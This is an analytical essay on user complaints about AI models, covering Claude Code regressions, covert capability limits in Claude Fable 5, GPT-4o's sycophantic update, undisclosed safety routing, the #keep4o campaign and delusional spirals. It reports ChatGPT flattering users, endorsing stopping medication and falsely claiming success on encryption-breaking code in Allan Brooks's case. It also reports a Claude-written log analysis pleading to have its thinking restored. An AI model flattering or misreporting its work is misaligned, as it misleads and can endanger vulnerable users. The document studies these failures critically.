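After the 2025 episode, Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the live service. About six months later users complained again, mainly about Claude Code, and the company's tests had again missed the cause. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traced the problem to three changes in the software around the model.

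On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "effort", which controls how long the model reasons, from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, and in internal tests medium effort was much faster and only slightly less intelligent. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium. The company restored the old default on 7 April and called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

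The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model can see the reasons for its earlier edits. Engineers meant to delete old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, the software deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices. The bug also stopped the system from reusing text it had already processed, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Engineers fixed it on 10 April.

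On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between the model's actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had found no harm. Engineers later tried removing instructions line by line and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that this instruction had caused a 3 per cent drop, and they withdrew it on 20 April. Few outsiders could have measured an effect this small. If someone reran 50 coding tasks a day and about half succeeded, each day's result would have a margin of error of 14 percentage points either way.

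Many of the Anthropic staff who used Claude Code had a different version from the one customers had. The caching bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of the experiments suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

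The admission changed some minds. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison thought users who said GPT-4 had got worse were more likely noticing old flaws as the novelty wore off. In April 2026, he wrote that the complaints about Claude Code were "grounded in real problems", though not in the model itself. Many customers were less forgiving. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and that some customers said they felt "gaslit".

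### Stella Laurenzo's logs

The most detailed complaint appeared in early April on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Its author used a username that readers soon linked to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. Laurenzo wrote that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering, and attached an analysis of months of logs. The logs came from the programmer Ben Vanik, who also posted the text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). The analysis covered 6,852 sessions and 234,760 actions, such as opening or editing a file.

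| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 actions | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These figures are strong evidence of one programmer's experience, and better evidence than an impression that Claude had become lazy, but they are not a controlled comparison. Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time in February and ten or more in March, on a wider range of projects, which could have changed both the work and how closely he supervised it. Other figures in the analysis are weaker. A script for detecting when Claude tried to stop early was triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before, but Vanik wrote it in response to that behaviour, so it may not have been running earlier. The analysis also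 reported that requests to the model rose eightyfold from February to March, but the February records were almost certainly incomplete. They contained 5,608 prompts and only 1,498 requests, although a prompt normally needs at least one request. Claude wrote the analysis itself, and its closing plea to have its ability to think restored is not evidence.

The analysis concluded that the model had begun to reason less. It closely linked the decline to Anthropic's gradual hiding of the text of the model's reasoning from the logs between 5 and 12 March. Each block of reasoning still carried a coded signature whose length closely tracked that of the reasoning. The analysis used these signatures to estimate that the typical block had shrunk from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February.

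Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that hiding the reasoning changed only the display. He named two other changes that did affect how much the model reasoned. Since 9 February the model had set the length of its reasoning at each step, which Anthropic calls adaptive thinking, and in early March the default effort level had dropped to medium. The analysis supports Cherny's claim about the hiding, because its estimates fell before the hiding started and barely changed while it was under way.

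InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) judged that the postmortem did not verify every claim, but that the symptoms aligned closely with the three causes. The dates fit less well. Files read per edit had already dropped from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, before any of the three changes. The lower default effort may explain some of the further fall in March. The caching bug could have affected only the last week of the data, which ended on 1 April, and the length limit came two weeks after the data ended. The postmortem confirms Laurenzo's general claim that Claude Code had got worse, and her suspicion that less reasoning was part of the problem, but it leaves the steepest part of the decline unexplained.

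Adaptive thinking is the obvious candidate for the cause of the February problems, although it isn't among the postmortem's three causes. Cherny supplied some evidence that it was at fault. A user on the forum Hacker News had sent identifiers for five bad sessions, and Cherny read the transcripts and checked them against the company's records. Every request had been sent at high effort, but the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, such as a version number. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested switching adaptive thinking off while the team investigated. One user said this made a huge difference, but another soon posted more failures with it off. The identifiers gave Anthropic specific sessions to check, which general complaints could not. Other users were angry that the company had closed Laurenzo's report on GitHub and was discussing a possible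 fault elsewhere.

### Right about the symptoms, unsure about the cause

Like the Cumbrian farmers, Claude's users were better at reporting symptoms than at diagnosing causes. In both years they correctly said that Claude had become less reliable, and some described the faults quite precisely. But Anthropic found no secret quantised model, and the hiding of Claude's reasoning turned out to affect only what users were shown.

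Many of the complainants were professional programmers, and some worked on AI, so they had contributory expertise in much of what they were talking about. They were lay only in that they had no access to the system's internals. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, complained in April that Claude Code was sloppy and ignored instructions even with effort set to the maximum. That setting ruled out the lower default effort level as the cause of his problems, but he could not have ruled out the caching bug, which nobody outside the company knew about.

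The most serious accusation was that Anthropic had deliberately made Claude worse to save computing power. The company denied this, writing in 2025 that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load and in 2026 that "we never intentionally degrade our models". These denials deserve less weight than its admissions of error. A company is unlikely to invent embarrassing bugs unless it is covering up something worse, but it would deny cheating its customers whether or not it had done so.

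By Anthropic's own account, part of the accusation is true. The company lowered the default effort knowing that results would be slightly less intelligent, and Cherny defended the new setting as a good balance between intelligence, delay and cost. He said a pop-up had told users about the change. One customer replied that he had noticed only when the quality of the output "nosedived", and that he lost about a day's work. Whether this was degradation depends on the distinction Narayanan and Kapoor drew in 2023 between a model's capability and its behaviour. The model could still do everything it could do before, but by default it did less. According to Nolan, people who used the desktop version on the Pro plan could not change the setting.

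The evidence for anything more secret is only circumstantial. In the same months Anthropic suffered outages and tightened its limits at peak hours, and it told Nolan that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure. OpenAI said in a leaked memo that Anthropic had failed to secure enough computing power, but OpenAI is a competitor. Reddit users had also noticed Claude Code passing subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and InfoQ pointed out that the postmortem did not address this. A shortage would give Anthropic a motive, but it doesn't show that the company acted on that motive. The caching bug made the system process the same text again, which doesn't fit well with a plan to save money.

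Vanik's logs allowed a rough test of whether Anthropic was rationing computing power. If it was, the model should have reasoned less when demand was high. But after 8 March the typical block of reasoning was about 18 per cent shorter in the evenings and at night than during American working hours. The analysis still concluded that reasoning varied with load, because it was shortest at 5pm and 7pm Pacific time and recovered late at night. This argument is weak, because it was easy to find individual hours that fitted after the main comparison had contradicted the theory, and because people may give the model different work at different times of day.

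Better outside tests exist, but they do not apply to Claude. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a way to check whether a provider is running the model it advertises. A later method, *API-TAIL* (2026), needs only 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents in fees. When a provider had substituted another model in a tenth of its replies, the method detected this at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Both methods were designed for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run for comparison, but Anthropic does not release Claude's weights. Both also test for a substituted model, so they might not detect that the advertised model was reasoning less.

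### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the suspicion that Anthropic might secretly weaken its product became more reasonable. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, a document describing the model's abilities and safety tests. In one paragraph, Anthropic disclosed that if the system detected a request for help with developing frontier language models, it would weaken the answer without telling the user. On other sensitive subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity, it openly switched to a less capable model. According to the passage Willison quoted, the hidden methods included altering the user's prompt and using "steering vectors", which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Anthropic expected the hidden weakening to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

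Sharon Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported that AI researchers objected within hours, including some safety specialists who usually sided with the company. The next day Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible. It would now openly send flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8, and Fortune (2026) added that programmers who connected their own software to the model would receive a reason. By 11 June Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) included a note that the company had replaced the original safeguard.

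None of this shows that Anthropic throttled Claude Code in the spring. Its stated aim in June was to avoid helping other developers who broke its terms of service, not to save computing power. The limits covered a narrow class of requests, and the company had disclosed them, though deep in a very long document. But people could no longer dismiss the throttling theory on the grounds that Anthropic would never secretly give customers a worse answer. In Bayesian terms, this raised the prior odds of throttling, although there was no new evidence about March and April.

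Users' complaints would probably never have exposed the hidden limits. At the invented rates used earlier, a fault in 0.03 per cent of replies would raise complaints from 1,000 to 1,003 per million. The critics knew about the limits because they had read the system card.

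## GPT-4o: flattery, hidden switching and the campaign to keep the model

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model until August 2025. In 2025 users complained that it had started to flatter them, and OpenAI withdrew the most flattering version within days. Users also complained that ChatGPT was handing their more emotional messages to another model, which OpenAI admitted but continued to do. When users protested against the removal of GPT-4o, OpenAI brought it back for paying customers, then removed it from ChatGPT permanently in February 2026.

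### The flattering update of April 2025

Users were complaining about ChatGPT's flattery before the update that made the complaints famous. eWeek's *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* traced the complaints to an earlier update, on 27 March 2025, after which Reddit threads about the model's relentless cheerfulness drew thousands of upvotes. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* later quoted a user's 18 April post calling ChatGPT "suddenly the biggest suckup I've ever met".

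OpenAI released another update on 24 and 25 April, and the flattery became absurd. When a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential". Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reported that the chatbot seemed to reassure a user who claimed to have saved a toaster instead of three cows and two cats. Other replies were dangerous. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), ChatGPT told a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth". Another user said that after an hour's conversation the model was insisting he was a messenger from God.

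Anyone with an account could test these claims by typing in a bad idea and reading the reply, so they were much easier to check than the complaints about Claude. Screenshots alone were weaker evidence, because they are easy to fake and a user can tell a chatbot to fawn before taking one. On Sunday 27 April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that "the last couple of" updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. That night engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

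### How approval ratings taught the model to flatter

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, was short. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, was fuller and described how the company trains an update. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

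The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Someone asks about a poor business plan, and the model can answer honestly or flatter. The main signal gives the honest answer 8 and the flattering one 6, while the thumbs data gives them 4 and 9. If w is the weight on the thumbs data, then

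total score = (1 − w) × main signal + w × thumbs signal

| Weight on thumbs data | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Training favours honesty up to a weight of about 29 per cent, but just above that it favours flattery for every question of this kind. The real weights are not public, but this may be why OpenAI's separate changes, which also involved memory and fresher data, each looked beneficial when engineers tested them alone.

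### Why the tests looked good

Before releasing the update, OpenAI evaluated its performance in mathematics, coding and chat, as well as its personality, and ran safety tests that mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version and the company compares their ratings and habits with everyone else's. The evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that people liked the update. None of the checks OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, although its written rules for its models forbade it.

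Expert testers on OpenAI's staff also spent time talking to the model, a step the company calls a "vibe check". Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, choosing good metrics over a few people's impressions, and later described this as "the wrong call". Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks. OpenAI promised to block future launches on the basis of such impressions, even when the metrics looked good.

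A New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees and is less favorable to OpenAI. The update, known internally as HH, had won the A/B test partly because users were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI had written that its testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy and worried more about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI overruled people who had correctly identified the problem, which is harder to excuse than overruling a vague unease. Georgetown Law had already asked what internal reports of sycophancy existed and what the company did about them.

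### Users as ratings and users as witnesses

OpenAI got opposite answers from its users before and after the launch. Before it, the company consulted them through ratings and usage figures. A rating records whether someone liked a reply at that moment, but not why, or whether the advice turned out well. After the launch, OpenAI heard from users who could say what was wrong with a reply and show it to other people.

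Averages also hide rare harm. In an invented example, users choose between replies from the old and new versions. In 99 per cent of cases the new reply is a little warmer, and users prefer it 53 per cent of the time. In the other 1 per cent it endorses something dangerous. If every user in those cases rejects the dangerous reply, users still prefer the new version 52.5 per cent of the time overall. If 70 per cent of them choose it because they enjoy being agreed with, the overall figure is 53.2 per cent.

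The dangerous replies therefore barely affect the result, and may even improve it. This problem is worse than the one Anthropic had with its bugs, because a programmer who gets broken code is likely to complain, even if the complaint isn't visible in the total, while someone who wants to stop taking medication and is told that this is brave may press the thumbs-up button.

The most useful witnesses were often people the flattery had not fooled. The user with the soggy cereal cafe was running a test. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) reports many more such tests, found in 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Users offered the chatbot business ideas they knew were weak, pretended to be someone else, or compared its answers with Claude's and Gemini's. Some noticed that it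 reversed its position when they rephrased a question. These are reasonable small experiments, but users' memories are less reliable. One user recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and later versions as agreeable, which doesn't fit OpenAI's account.

OpenAI did not respond the same way to users' earlier complaints. It restored the late March update, one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had just called sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The late March version became the default again during a spring and summer when some users fell into delusional spirals, long exchanges in which their false beliefs and the chatbot's replies strengthened each other. The users who complained in April had exposed the worst version, but many people took the rollback to mean the problem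 was over.

### Messages sent to another model

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days. Many of those users wanted GPT-4o for personal conversations, which OpenAI now planned to handle differently. On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would "soon" send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing "signs of acute distress", to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The switch would happen whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI said its tests had found that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently.

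In late September users complained about GPT-4o's replies. On 27 September one posted evidence on X that ChatGPT was passing messages to a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety", which OpenAI had never mentioned. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the same day that the company was testing a "safety routing system". In a statement reproduced in Willison (2025), he gave the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", a much broader category than acute distress. The system switched models one message at a time, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

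The next day, a user called Lex published *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025), an audit of 48 exchanges that used the data attached to each reply to identify which model had written it. Lex had given the chatbot a persona named Nexus. GPT-5 answered a plain request to distil the last reply, but the safety model answered when Lex wrote "That's amazing, Nexus" before making the same request. The safety model also answered a remark that something was "a welcome one" and a question about how the views of Nexus and the language model differed, though none of these messages showed distress.

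The model names are strong evidence that the switching happened and that it affected harmless messages. The audit is weaker evidence of what triggered a switch. Lex mainly classified messages that had triggered one, so the results do not show how often similar messages caused no switch. The matched pair came from a continuing conversation, so earlier messages might also have affected the result. The test also used GPT-5's automatic setting, which already chose between models, so it could not show on its own that OpenAI was overriding users' choice of GPT-4o. Turley's statement provided that evidence, since he was responding to what he called "the strong reactions to 4o responses".

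Lex called the system undisclosed, which was only partly true. OpenAI had announced the plan 25 days earlier, giving acute distress as one example of a trigger. But it had not said that the system was now running or that an affectionate remark could set it off, and The Decoder reported that ChatGPT did not notify users when it switched models. Users also could not turn the switching off, and one subscriber quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater".

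The users were right that OpenAI was replacing the model they had chosen, and that it did so more widely than its announcement suggested. Unlike Claude's users, they could point to a model name in their own data, so the company could hardly say they had imagined the switch. Some also accused OpenAI of switching them to inferior models. Whether those models were inferior depends on what the users wanted from the conversation, because a model that is better at recognising a crisis may be worse company.

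### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI had not expected much resistance to removing GPT-4o in August. During the launch of GPT-5, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Within hours, thousands of people were posting protests, many under the hashtag #keep4o. One told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

OpenAI had a commercial reason to listen. In October Turley told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. The same month, Altman promised a version of ChatGPT that could show more of the behaviour people had liked in GPT-4o (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026).

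OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It reported that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day and that users' feedback about warmth had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The figure understates demand, because people using ChatGPT for free could not choose GPT-4o, but it is still good evidence that the campaigners were a small minority.

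In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) analysed 150 posts by campaigners from 8 and 9 August, over 90 per cent of them from X. Emotional attachment to the model appeared in 78 per cent of the Japanese posts and 38 per cent of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to culture, but the sample is small and the people who post in each language may differ in other ways.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. Two researchers coded every post by hand, using ten codes. About 13 per cent of posts described dependence on GPT-4o as a tool; one user called it "my partner in my creative business". About 27 per cent described a relationship, including one with a persona called Rui, who the user insisted could not exist on another model. About 6 per cent did both. Well over half fitted none of the codes,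 so most posts did not describe a bond with the model, even at the height of the protest.

Lai also examined how private disappointment became a public cause. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 28 per cent also used the language of rights, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Posts about lost choice were not clearly more likely to express grief. Of the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", 52 per cent talked about rights. This fits Lai's view that people objected to the way OpenAI removed the model as well as to losing it. However, the analysis matched words, and someone who writes that a company "forced" a change on them is already close to making a complaint about rights.

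The largest study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), covers 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu used the language model GPT-4o mini to sort them according to a written codebook. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 22,879 included a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. Each post could count towards at most two reasons.

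| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, or the continuity of a relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25% |
| Personal support and a shared history of work | 11% |

Of the roughly 27,600 campaign posts that made a specific demand, 46 per cent asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, slightly more than the 42 per cent that asked for continued access to GPT-4o. About 13 per cent objected to portrayals of the users as addicted, deluded or fake.

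Wu's percentages are provisional because the checks on the coding are unfinished. So far, one person and five language models have recoded the reasons in a sample of 200 posts, and they agreed fairly well on the main ones. The coding of demands has not yet been checked in this way. Wu's posts came from only 6,270 accounts, about ten posts each, and posts by the same person are not independent testimony. Lai's came from 381 accounts. Neither study can show what GPT-4o's users in general thought.

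### Had the newer models lost their empathy?

Many campaigners said that newer models were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested that claim by giving three OpenAI models the same scripted conversations. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios of ten user messages each, including grief, panic attacks, a lonely retiree and a 17-year-old who self-harms. The researchers ran each scenario five times on each model, and an automated judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

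| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant. If the models were equally empathetic, chance would produce differences at least this large about 12 per cent of the time. The newer models were significantly better at detecting a crisis but significantly worse at avoiding advice that should come from a professional. Some gaps were much larger at particular points in a conversation. In the self-harm scenario, GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 on the second and third messages, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. In the scenario with the lonely retiree, GPT-4o's score fell from 10 to 4.0 by the eighth message, while GPT-5-mini's stayed at about 9.9. In the panic attack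 scenario, GPT-4o scored 9.7 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini scored 7.6.

Keeman and Keeman conclude that users misread a change in safety as a loss of empathy. Their data cannot support that conclusion, mainly because they did not test the models that users were comparing. The campaigners had gone from GPT-4o to the full GPT-5 and its successors in ChatGPT. The study compared GPT-4o with GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, and o4-mini, a small reasoning model that never replaced GPT-4o as the default. It also ran all three through the API, which programmers use to connect their own software to the models, so the test left out ChatGPT's instructions, its memory and months of shared history.

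Keeman and Keeman may also have tested the wrong version of GPT-4o. Wu points out that the latest fixed version in the API dates from November 2024, before the spring 2025 updates that changed the model's personality. A separate API version tracked the one in ChatGPT, but OpenAI removed it in February 2026. If they used the ordinary API version, they tested a model that many campaigners had last used more than a year earlier.

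The test also told every model to "be warm, helpful, and honest about your limitations". A model that is cold by default may be warm when told to be, so this instruction could have hidden the difference that users described. Small differences were also hard to see because all three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10. The published averages and spreads put GPT-5-mini 0.10 points ahead of GPT-4o, with a margin of error of about 0.23 points. That rules out a large advantage for GPT-4o on this scale, but it doesn't show that the scale measures what users missed.

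No human clinician checked the scores, and the paper cites research in which apologetic wording swayed automated judges of safety. The scoring tool, EmpathyC, belongs to Keido Labs, a company the first author founded. The authors declare this and have published their scenarios so that others can repeat the test. But the company has an interest in the paper's main recommendation, that developers should measure several kinds of psychological safety when they replace a model.

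The paper also suggests that users might have felt a difference because GPT-4o's replies varied more than GPT-5-mini's, and people may have remembered a few brilliant ones. However, o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and nobody campaigned for it. Keeman and Keeman answer that few people used o4-mini for conversation. This is plausible, but their explanation remains untested.

The crisis-detection result is better supported because other researchers found something similar. In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford working with Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also found a significant improvement in simulated crises. The newer models were probably safer in this respect, whether or not they were colder.

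### Unhealthy attachment or real loss

Some people at OpenAI saw the campaign as another reason to retire the model. Wu quotes a member of its technical staff, who posts as "roon", calling GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoping it would die soon. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a psychologist's view that "feel-good hormones" made it hard to let go of the model. Naito argues that once users see a model as a companion, they experience even a safety improvement as a bereavement, and such improvements become harder for the company to make.

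There is a good argument for discounting what attached users say about the model's benefits. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o partly on approval, and a model trained that way tends to win users' affection whether or not it helps them. A user whom the model harmed is therefore almost as likely to say "It understood me" as one whom it helped, so the statement is weak evidence of a benefit.

But this argument applies only to claims about benefit. Attached users also made claims about how the model behaved, and several of these were true. They said that its style had gone, and OpenAI acknowledged that they preferred its "conversational style and warmth" and adjusted later models. They also said, correctly, that ChatGPT was sending their messages to a different model. People who talk to a model every day are well placed to notice such things. Ignoring them because they call the model a friend would be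 testimonial injustice if the reason is contempt for lonely people. It would also miss most of the campaign, since in Wu's count nearly two thirds of the posts that gave reasons cited neither trust nor a relationship.

Wu takes the campaign as evidence of a real loss. Although a company knows how its model runs, only users know how it affects their work and lives, and a new model can score higher on average while being worse for some of them. The April update supports this, because OpenAI's tests missed a change in conversational style that users noticed almost at once. Noshin and colleagues add that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often wanted affirming replies and found them supportive. A model that agreed less could be worse for these people even if it was better at mathematics.

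The April update is also the best reply to Wu. Users in the A/B test liked HH and came back to it more often, even though it was a bad model. People can wrongly feel that a chatbot is helping them. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although people who were already struggling may have used it more. Users are also badly placed to notice when a chatbot misses a crisis, which is where GPT-4o did worst. The hashtag attracted people who wanted the model back, and families suing OpenAI over deaths that followed conversations with ChatGPT had no reason to post under it.

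The campaigners' account of what they lost therefore deserves more belief than their account of what GPT-4o did for them. They had lost a particular style of conversation and, in some cases, a way of working, and no benchmark score could refute that. Nobody yet knows whether GPT-4o was good for them. To find out, researchers would have to let former users talk to GPT-4o and its successors without telling them which was which, and then follow their health for months. Naito, Lai and Wu instead studied posts, and Keeman and Keeman studied scripted conversations with no human users.

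## People who report chatbot-fed delusions

While some users campaigned to keep GPT-4o, others said that talking to ChatGPT had made them lose touch with reality. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a professor at Aarhus University in Denmark, had already suggested in 2023 that chatbots could worsen delusions, which are false beliefs held despite clear evidence against them. According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he has since heard from many users and especially their relatives. In June 2025 The New York Times and Rolling Stone published long accounts of such breakdowns, one of which ended with police killing a man.

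A relative of Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Canada, became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and spent three weeks in hospital involuntarily. Brisson searched Reddit for similar stories and wrote to about 25 people in the first week. About ten replied, and their stories included six deaths or hospitalisations, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). The replies can't be used to estimate how common such cases are, because Brisson was looking for people in trouble, but they showed that his relative was not alone. The Reddit chat grew into the Human Line Project, a support group of about 200 people who are recovering from a delusional spiral or are friends and relatives of someone who had one. Its moderators invited researchers and journalists to meet members who wanted to talk.

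Unlike Claude's programmers, someone who says he spent weeks believing a chatbot was alive is also saying that his judgment failed, so a listener can reasonably wonder whether his memory of the chatbot's words is also unreliable. A complete chat log removes most of that doubt because it shows what both sides wrote.

Researchers had found before the headlines that people with a history of mental illness can also describe in useful detail what chatbots do to them. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Okoli and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 283 people with lived experience of mental health problems, nearly all recruited through a website that collects feedback on products. The researchers used their accounts of bad experiences with AI to list 19 chatbot behaviours, 21 harmful effects (including emotional attachment, social withdrawal and existential crises) and 15 personal circumstances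 that can shape the harm. Seven people from an advisory board with lived experience then discussed the results in workshops. Because the survey asked for bad experiences, the list shows what can go wrong but not how often. It also separates the chatbot's behaviour from the user's circumstances, which proved useful later when psychiatrists began to argue about which was to blame.

### Allan Brooks

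Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto, had used ChatGPT for recipes and once to ask whether shepherd's pie would kill his dog. On 6 May 2025, after watching a video about pi with his son, he asked it to explain the number. *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, DT Next's republication of a New York Times article, reports that he spent 300 hours in the conversation over the next 21 days, an average of more than 14 hours a day.

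Early on, Brooks remarked that physicists seemed to be taking a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the Times, thought this was where the replies turned from accurate to flattering. Eight hours after his first question, Brooks said he had not finished high school and asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy". He asked for a reality check more than 50 times in all, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

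ChatGPT, which Brooks had named Lawrence, told him that their new mathematics could break the encryption that protects payments worldwide. At first it wrote real programs to show this, but when they made little headway, it falsely claimed success. The mathematician Terence Tao examined the formulas and programs for the Times and was not persuaded, but Brooks lacked the training to see the problem. On ChatGPT's advice, he wrote to the US National Security Agency and other bodies, and telephoned Canada's cybersecurity centre. ChatGPT also suggested that he call himself an "independent security researcher" on LinkedIn so that people would take him seriously. One American government mathematician replied, asking for proof. ChatGPT explained everyone else's silence as a sign of how serious the discovery was.

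The silence made Brooks doubt it. He described what had happened to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true near zero. After a long argument, ChatGPT conceded that it wasn't true. Brooks complained to OpenAI, whose first replies looked automated. Eventually a support agent wrote that his case showed "a critical failure in the safeguards". The Times found him through a comment he posted on Reddit.

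Brooks gave the newspaper his entire chat history, about 90,000 words of his own and more than a million of ChatGPT's. Anyone who doubted the reporters' interpretation could check it against the same record. Fortune (2025) covered a separate analysis by Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI. In November 2025 Brooks joined a group of lawsuits against OpenAI, which gave him a financial interest in his story, but he had already handed over the evidence.

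In May, Brooks told officials that he could break encryption. That summer he told journalists that a chatbot had persuaded him he could. The officials who didn't believe him and the journalists who did were both right, and the same transcript supports both decisions. Judging Brooks simply as reliable or unreliable would have led to a mistake about one of the two claims.

The transcript did not settle whether Brooks had been ill. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, read hundreds of pages of it and saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features". She pointed to his racing ideas, his lack of food and sleep, and his use of cannabis, which can cause psychosis, a loss of contact with reality. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without trouble. A therapist who began seeing him in July, more than a month after the episode ended, did not think he had been psychotic or clinically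 delusional. The therapist could talk to Brooks, while Vasan had only written evidence, though it was detailed and came from the episode itself.

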